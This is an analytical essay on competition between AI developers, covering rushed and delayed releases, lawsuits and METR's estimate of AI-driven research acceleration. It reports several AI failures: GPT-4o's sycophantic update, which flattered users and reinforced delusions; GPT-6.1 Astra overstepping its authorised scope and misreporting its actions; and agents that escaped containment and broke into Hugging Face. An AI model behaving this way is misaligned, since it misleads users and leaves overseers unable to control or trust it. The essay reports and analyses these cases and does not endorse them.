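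Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a company released a faulty model.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used its memory of past chats and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes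 prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. So the only warning came from expert testers, who felt a vague unease about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because its numbers were good, and later called this "the wrong call".

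The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a fault that lasted four or five days could reach many of them.

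OpenAI's account doesn't attribute the decision to a rival or a deadline, though it would be surprising if the company had volunteered such a reason. Even so, the problem doesn't seem to have been a lack of time. Another week of the same tests would have produced the same good results, but using that week to design a proper test based on the testers' unease might have stopped the release.

Competition may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI trained the model partly on what pleased customers, and then relied on their approval when deciding to release it. The race to the top depends on customers rewarding safer products, but here they at first rewarded a worse one. Their complaints then helped get the update withdrawn within days, so customer pressure did correct a fault that users could see.

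The episode also bears on how well safety techniques spread. By the end of 2022, Anthropic researchers had published tests for sycophancy that anyone could download, and OpenAI was studying related problems. Yet OpenAI did not use such a test to decide on a release until its own product had failed in public.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve a model that did poorly in alignment tests is consistent with the first promise.

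It is unclear how much harm the update did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the update made this problem much worse, but acknowledges that the problem began before the update and that nobody knows how common it is.

The dates of two cases support this caution. Raine died about two weeks before the update. ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a great mathematical discovery, but most of those conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. According to the Florida Attorney General, Adler examined Brooks's chats and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages. If the restored version could behave like that, the update was only part of the problem, and withdrawing it did not make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users.

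### What automated tests can miss

OpenAI's argument that automation saves time without weakening the tests is partly right. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations. A human tester who holds 100 conversations a day for 60 days has about a 45% chance of seeing it. An automated system that runs 50,000 conversations overnight has a more than 99% chance. It can also repeat the test on every new version of the model, which no human team could do.

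These invented figures assume that the automated system can detect the fault. If nobody has written a test for it, the system could run 50,000 conversations and report no problems. This is roughly what happened with the sycophantic update. Automation therefore works best for known dangers, but a new model may have unfamiliar ones. Some tests, such as uplift trials, also depend on people working at human speed.

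A company could support the argument by publishing how many serious faults testers found in each week of testing, and whether people or automated systems found them. Shorter tests would be reasonable if testers found almost all the faults in the first few days. But if they were still finding serious faults when the company released the model, the release was too early.

### Models released before their safety reports

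When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card or model card that describes how they tested it and what they found. In 2025, several companies published these documents only after the release, or not at all.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. It also linked its faster release schedule to the need to keep up with the industry. Competition is therefore a likely reason for the early launch, though not necessarily for the late model card. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the transparency promises it made at the Seoul summit.

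xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in late August. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. The day before the launch, an existing version of Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed a faulty update to the instructions given to that version, so the missing report on Grok 4 did not cause the incident. But the timing shows how little a serious public failure delayed the next release.

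OpenAI was also inconsistent. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

When a company publishes such a document late, outsiders have to take its word about the tests for the first weeks after release, when they might have objected. Lateness also postpones any influence that careful testing might have on rivals and job candidates. It does not prove that the tests themselves were late or weak, and none of these delays is known to have caused an accident.

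### The states' lawsuits

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI faced around 80 lawsuits from states and from people who said its products had harmed them, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). Eight states had sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in the pursuit of profit, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

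As evidence, the eight states' suits are closer to one allegation than to eight. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, and that large passages are identical. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then.

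California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face break-in the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed several weeks of signs that the models had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

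The harm in this case is real, and the missing safety steps, containment and monitoring, are specific. The link to competition is weaker, since the opening of the complaint describes a general preference for speed but no particular rival or launch date. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Break-ins by Anthropic, Google and Meta models support that reply. But developers could all make the same mistake because the problem is technically difficult or because they are all hurrying, so the reply doesn't rule out competition as a cause.

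The lawsuits could make rushed releases more expensive, whatever the courts decide. In the two-company game, an expected penalty above 1.5 for choosing Fast would make Careful the better choice. Settlements can be large. In August, Meta agreed to a settlement, valued by the Associated Press at $18 billion, over teenagers' use of social media. It also agreed to stronger protections for children, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

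### Hurried releases that leave no record

Side by side, the cases show how seldom there is good evidence on all three questions at once.

| Case | Was a rival the cause? | Step shortened or skipped | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing and Bard, 2023 | Yes | Tests of long chats; a negative internal review (reported) | Threatening replies, embarrassment |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Probably | Catastrophic-risk tests cut to a week (reported) | None traced to the short tests |
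| OpenAI's tests, 2025 | Competition in general | Days for some testers (reported) | None known |
| Sycophantic update, 2025 | No evidence | No sycophancy test; testers' doubts overruled | Real, but of unknown extent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Likely for Google; unknown for xAI | Public safety documents | None known |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Alleged in general terms | Containment and monitoring | An attack on another company |

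The list is also a biased sample. Journalists and lawyers investigate releases that went wrong or upset staff, not hurried releases that went well. Suppose companies made 100 releases, 40 of them hurried, and 4 of the hurried ones went badly. If 6 of the 60 unhurried releases also went badly, both groups would have a failure rate of 10%. If only 1 of the 60 did, the hurried releases would have failed six times as often. The list would contain the same four hurried failures in both cases, so it can't show whether haste made failure more likely.

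The absence of a catastrophe over a few years is weak evidence that short tests protect against rare disasters. If a hurried test raised the chance that a release caused a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%, 40 hurried releases would still have an 82% chance of causing none.

A complete register of releases would remove much of the bias. For every major model, a developer could state when it finished the final version, when each safety test began and ended, and whether it had moved the launch date. Researchers could then compare releases that came within days of a rival's with those that didn't, and count the serious faults that emerged in each group. Companies have little reason to publish such dates voluntarily, but the lawsuits may reveal some, since courts can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages about launches.

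## Releases delayed for safety

Companies have also kept finished models off the market. A delay is better evidence of concern for safety than a published policy, because the company gives up sales. But a company may also delay because it is short of chips, wants publicity, or fears lawsuits and new laws. And a delay does little good for the rest of the industry if competitors use the time to overtake the company.

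### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and released it to customers in March 2023. By then ChatGPT had been available for three and a half months. Anthropic postponed the public race between chatbots by at most about seven months, the time between training Claude and ChatGPT's release. The delay was probably shorter, since Anthropic would have needed some of that time to turn a research model into a product.

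Anthropic couldn't have held off the race for much longer, since OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 in autumn 2022.

The decision also set no example for other companies at the time, because few people outside Anthropic knew about it. The rumour that led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT's release was reportedly about Anthropic, which was holding back its own chatbot. Anthropic didn't explain its caution publicly until March 2023, after the race had begun.

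Anthropic gave up the chance to have the first popular chatbot. ChatGPT still had far more users than Claude in early 2026, though nobody can say how much of that gap is due to the 2022 delay. Safety may not have been the only reason for waiting, since Anthropic was little more than a year old and might have struggled to serve many users anyway. But the company kept the decision quiet, so publicity can't have been the motive.

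### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was withholding the model from general release because of a leap in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic first has models of the Mythos class |
| April | Selected organisations get Mythos Preview |
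| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well in a simulated attack run by AISI |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale with added safeguards |
| June 12–30 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls |
| August | Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.3 comes close to American models at hacking |

Constantin reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The dates support this estimate. For about three months, Anthropic had a model that no rival was known to match at hacking, and it kept that model off the general market. By the time Fable 5 went on sale, OpenAI had caught up on AISI's test. However, Anthropic's own staff could still use the model before its release, so the company gave up sales without necessarily giving up the model's help with research.

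How much the partners gained is less clear, since finding thousands of flaws with Mythos helped them only once someone fixed those flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That figure doesn't cover the partners or show how many of the issues were serious.

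Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This supports the decision to restrict Mythos more than it supports the benefits of the programme. Attackers gain most from a model that can exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find them first. (A working exploit does help a defender decide which flaw to repair first.)

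The restriction still gave defenders some time. Selected organisations had Mythos for about two months before the public could buy Fable 5, and for about four months before GLM-5.3, which Anthropic said in October nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic apparently had the model for two months before outside defenders could use it in April. If the purpose was to let them repair their software first, earlier access would have helped.

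OpenAI now also makes organisations register before they use its most capable hacking models. It may have copied Anthropic, but its own framework calls for stronger safeguards on models with such abilities, and it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, which is a small sign that delaying a dangerous model has become normal even for a company that gives its models away.

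Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises it. A small programme also needs fewer chips than a general release and makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on Mythos's answers. Figures for Anthropic's spare computing capacity that spring would show whether it could have served the public.

But a shortage of chips doesn't explain the safeguards. Fable 5's broad biology block annoyed paying customers, and a company that was only waiting for more chips had no need to add it. Anthropic's own policy didn't require it to restrict Mythos either. Safety was probably a large part of the reason, although Anthropic lost less by waiting for months if it couldn't have served everyone anyway.

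The suspension later in June was different because the government imposed the controls, so only the months of delay before June 9 count as a voluntary sacrifice. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to do it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the next month. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), it was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

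Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported what it had done. These faults are worse together than either is alone, because a person can correct an agent that oversteps if it says so afterwards. They also matter more because OpenAI meant the model to work with less supervision.

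The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than the Mythos delay hurt Anthropic. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before the news. Its customers already had a flagship model only a few weeks old. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared, depending on which October date OpenAI had in mind.

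GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, which is consistent with OpenAI having used the extra weeks to correct the faults. But Gray Swan couldn't test the earlier version because OpenAI never released it, so the results don't show how much the model changed.

OpenAI had good financial reasons to cancel the launch. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Florida was already suing the company over its safety testing, so releasing a model that had just failed safety tests would have been very hard to defend in court. Because customer demand, legal risk and safety concerns all favored cancelling, the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous only to outsiders.

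In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Seventeen months later, it held back a model that had failed two evaluations. This decision shows that alignment tests can stop a launch at a company under heavy competitive pressure.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced several steps that together make up Anthropic's broadest slowdown so far.

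| Step | Stated purpose | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general releases of new frontier models | Bring misuse classifiers up to the standard that more capable models need | Until they improve |
| Move pretraining of the next model from November to January | Better protection for the weights, better alignment | At least six weeks |
| Move more than 100 technical staff | More work on alignment, security and safeguards | No end date announced |
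| Keep each new frontier model out of research on improving its successors | A first step towards a limit on AI that improves itself | 14 days after training |

The first two steps, the release pause and the six-week pretraining delay, affect different models. The pause applies to models that Anthropic has already trained. The delay applies to a model that doesn't exist yet, because pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers keep what they have. The staff came from pretraining, from running models for users, and from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. They include several of the most senior people working on capabilities.

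Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the release pause delayed some launches and that Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei doesn't say when the pause began. It was either short or quite selective, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on November 9. The company had made the opposite choice in June, releasing Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise biology classifier.

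Because of the pause, Anthropic isn't offering the public a model that is better than its current product. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes charts in which Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells.

### How much time the delays buy

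Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up half of a three-month lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it most needs to slow down, but grants that the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

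Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates a far smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that the six-week wait causes a median delay of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Six weeks of delay and three days differ so much because Anthropic postpones one training run but continues its research. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, six weeks of research would let the delayed run get about 14% more out of the same chips in January than it would have in November. Anthropic can also keep improving the models it has already pretrained. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives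 an example of how much this later training can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but because of later training, GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5.

Lifland's estimate measures how much later dangerous AI arrives, but Anthropic's main aim was to have better security and alignment ready before it trains the next model. All six weeks count toward that aim. For example, a team that needs a month to fix a flaw in the security around model weights can do so before there are new weights to steal.

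Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, provided that Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is taking over AI research. Amodei also wants a law that would impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, on every frontier developer. Lifland's medians for the two versions, all very uncertain, are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
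|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

So the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself is less than a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. This is to be expected from a company that fears being overtaken, and it roughly shows how far Anthropic will go alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughable and compares it to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if every wait delayed the next generation by its full length, six waits would add only 84 days.

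Lifland is more charitable and sees some value in the practice. A company that has never kept its best model out of its own research doesn't know what problems that would cause, and 14 days is long enough to find out.

### Other reasons for the November delays

Amodei says no security incident or safety scare prompted the pretraining delay. If he is right, the delay was more voluntary than OpenAI's cancellation, but it is also harder for outsiders to verify. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for later stages, as it would have done anyway. The unreleased November model makes this suspicion more plausible, since Anthropic seems to have pretrained a much stronger model shortly before the pause. Another commenter replied that staff would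 probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

A shortage of chips is a less convincing explanation, at least for pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people tend to overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses to train its models. But McCandlish was describing models already released, and the next one may need much more.

Amodei's announcement also came at a useful moment for Anthropic. Democrats had just won the House of Representatives and, as Johnson notes, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. The six-week delay, which began in late November, ends around the time the new Congress sits. Amodei's essay proposes a federal law and presents Anthropic's own steps as a first move towards following it, so the delay helps him argue that the law is practical. A company can want a law for good reasons and still benefit from having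 helped to write it. Thompson (2026) made a similar point about slowing down in general in *Frontier Overhangs*, published in September. He thought it might be sincere and would also be strategically useful to the leading developers.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf complained the same month that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic held the sale on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a share sale. Amodei announced the delays 11 days later.

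Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because newly listed shares often move sharply and the essay contained much else. But investors who believed that Anthropic was giving up half its lead would probably have sold. They may have agreed with Lifland that six weeks of this kind of delay would set the company back very little. If investors did reward caution, they supplied some of the market pressure that Amodei describes, and also gave Anthropic a reason other than safety to announce a delay.

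Some of the doubts could be settled soon. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its employees. They could say whether a pretraining run was ready to start in November, and whether the reassigned staff are still working on safety in the spring. Amodei has also promised to extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original announcement, because by then rivals would have had time to gain on the company.

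### Whether rivals slowed down too

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". That was before Anthropic's November delays, so the delays can't have inspired the pause. Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, published in mid-September, could have, but OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, which seems a likelier cause.

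The order of events is consistent with a race to the top in which OpenAI sometimes leads, but also with two companies responding separately to the same alarming events that summer. Either way, Anthropic took less of a risk in November than it would have in the spring, because its closest competitor had recently lost time too. Google DeepMind showed less sign of slowing. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

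The clearest case of one company answering another involved disclosing information. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, which developers normally keep secret, and proposed using such figures to set common limits. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's record and said he was "responding in kind" (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic named OpenAI as the example it was following, which imitators almost never do. Matching that example required Anthropic to reveal a secret but not to delay anything.

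## Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays in 2026 lasted weeks or months. If Anthropic's success has been speeding up every developer for years, those delays offset only a small part of the effect. Amodei acknowledges this effect in his November essay, writing that a leading company can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years but that its record supports the strategy, and he points to times when the company gave up revenue or much of its lead. Those examples show what Anthropic gave up to be cautious, but not how much its success sped up other developers.

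### How one company's success speeds up others

When one company releases a better model, its rivals have to respond or lose customers. A rival that wants to launch three months early can't easily cut training, because its model has to beat the one it is responding to, so it is more likely to cut testing or product work. Rushing can therefore make a release less safe without speeding up AI progress. Progress speeds up only if the rival also moves people and chips into research on more capable models.

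Success also attracts money, which pays for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

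Methods spread too, even when a company tries to keep them secret. Rivals learn from a release that something is possible and which lines of research are worth trying, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. This makes it harder for a careful leader to be open, because the details that would let outsiders judge its models' risks may also help its competitors.

The newest mechanism is that AI models help build their successors. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. A simplified version of the reasoning (not Kwa's own calculation) assumes that code and everything else matter equally to research,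 so output grows with the square root of each. Eight times the code, with nothing else changed, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If code counted for only a third, output would double.

### METR's measurement

METR published a much more direct measurement on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

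The benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then.

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Growth of the index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
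| The same, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth of the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80%, a subjective guess |

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Researchers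 who set up experiments faster may still wait weeks for a training run.

The gains are on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and METR was unsure how far they extend to messier work. Still, it found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

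Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. If the reason for the redactions is sound, Anthropic has knowledge that would speed up its rivals and is right to withhold it. But the secrecy also weakens one of the mechanisms Amodei describes, in which detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight.

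A gap that matters more for the race-to-the-top argument concerns how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figure would have helped show whether the company uses its success to support safety work or mostly to go faster.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought existing models had already crossed that threshold, judging from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her. Mowshowitz writes that he wasn't surprised, but that some well-informed people were. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup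 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The doubling is in how fast Anthropic improves its own models, and METR did not study its effect on other companies. The lower figure for all developers doesn't measure that effect either. METR suggests it may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic really has sped up more than its rivals, its lead should grow, and in the early formal models a larger lead leaves more room for safety. If they have all sped up equally, a shared technology is a more likely cause than Anthropic's example.

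### Do release dates respond to one another?

Companies have sometimes admitted to speeding up releases in response to rivals. Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT's release because of a rumour about Anthropic. Release dates alone are much weaker evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. A user's comment in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) suggests that Google released Gemini 4 Neon in the week before the 30th. Frequent releases can cluster like this by chance, even if no company is responding to another. If three rivals each made eight notable releases a year on random dates, any given Anthropic release would have about a 63% chance of falling within a week of a rival's.

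Even when a company does release a model in response to a competitor, it may change only the release date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, but it had already trained the model. OpenAI could have launched it early without developing its next generation of models any sooner.

An unexpected interruption would be a better test. US government export controls took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to rivals' readiness. Companies plan launches months ahead, so this was too short to reveal much about their behaviour. Anthropic's current pause on general releases of new frontier models could be more informative, because rivals know about it and it may last longer. If they now take longer to launch their own models, Anthropic's releases had probably been hurrying them. OpenAI's separate slowdown will make the result harder to interpret,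 so Google's behaviour would be the clearest evidence.

### The field without Anthropic

How much Anthropic has sped up AI depends on what its staff, investors and customers would have done without it. Its founders came from OpenAI, and some of them might have stayed there. Many investors would have backed another AI company. A business that now pays for Claude to write code would probably have bought a competing assistant, perhaps a worse one.

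How much a second company adds to industry revenue depends on how many of its sales would otherwise have gone to competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that one company starts the year with revenue of 70 and grows 3.5-fold, while a second starts with 30 and grows tenfold. They end the year at 245 and 300, for a total of 545. Without the second company, the total would have been 245, less than half as much, if none of its sales had gone elsewhere. If half had gone to the first company, the total would have been 395, so the second company's presence would have added 38%. Todd's growth rates are compatible with either case. METR's finding on training compute suggests that extra money for bigger training runs did not cause Anthropic's recent speedup, although money also pays for the computers that run AI research agents.

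Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which limits how much Anthropic's own inventions can have advanced the frontier, since a rival would have reached the same level soon after. The automation of AI research does not depend on Anthropic either, as OpenAI also reports that AI is helping its research. According to InfoQ, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has predicted that fundamental advances in pretraining research could come in a cluster as early as 2027.

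A critic can reply that rivals are close behind because they are chasing the leader. This may be partly true, and the gap between companies doesn't show how fast the rivals would have moved without a leader to chase. The evidence supports the view that Anthropic has probably sped up the field somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. But even a small speedup now may matter more than a larger one did in 2023, because the models that arrive sooner help build the next ones.

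### Calvin and Amodei

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, made the objection in October 2026 with a list of examples. Critics had attacked a draft AI safety bill that leaked from Anthropic, and Calvin thought the company's response avoided the main issue. Constantin reports that Amodei answered on October 21 in a long public post. He thanked Calvin, said that companies of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism, and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes. Mowshowitz sets out Calvin's nine points and Amodei's answers.

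| Calvin's point | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, older than his call for pacing |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy internal spending on computing to speed up AI research | The same |
| A scaling policy without the promise to pause alone | Needed for flexibility |
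| A separate, weaker compliance framework that does not bind internal use | Needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, blaming break-ins by Claude on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals | Could have been handled better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House Accord | Could have been handled better |
| A draft bill that would override much state law and set a high bar for blocking dangerous AI | Could have been handled better |

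Amodei then listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer:

1. Helping to pass California's SB 53, and arguing for a stronger version
2. Strict biological safeguards
3. Delaying the general release of Mythos-class models
4. Publishing his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
5. Refusing the Department of War's terms
6. Supporting export controls on chips
7. Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
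8. Publishing extensive reports on its models and their risks
9. Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He argued that these far outweigh Calvin's list, and that much of what Calvin criticised follows from the strategy of leading by example.

Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme", but he thinks other considerations forced several of them. In his view, Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. He thinks its approach suits a world in which AI safety is hard but competent people who care about it can solve it. If the problems are much harder than that, he expects things to go badly whoever leads.

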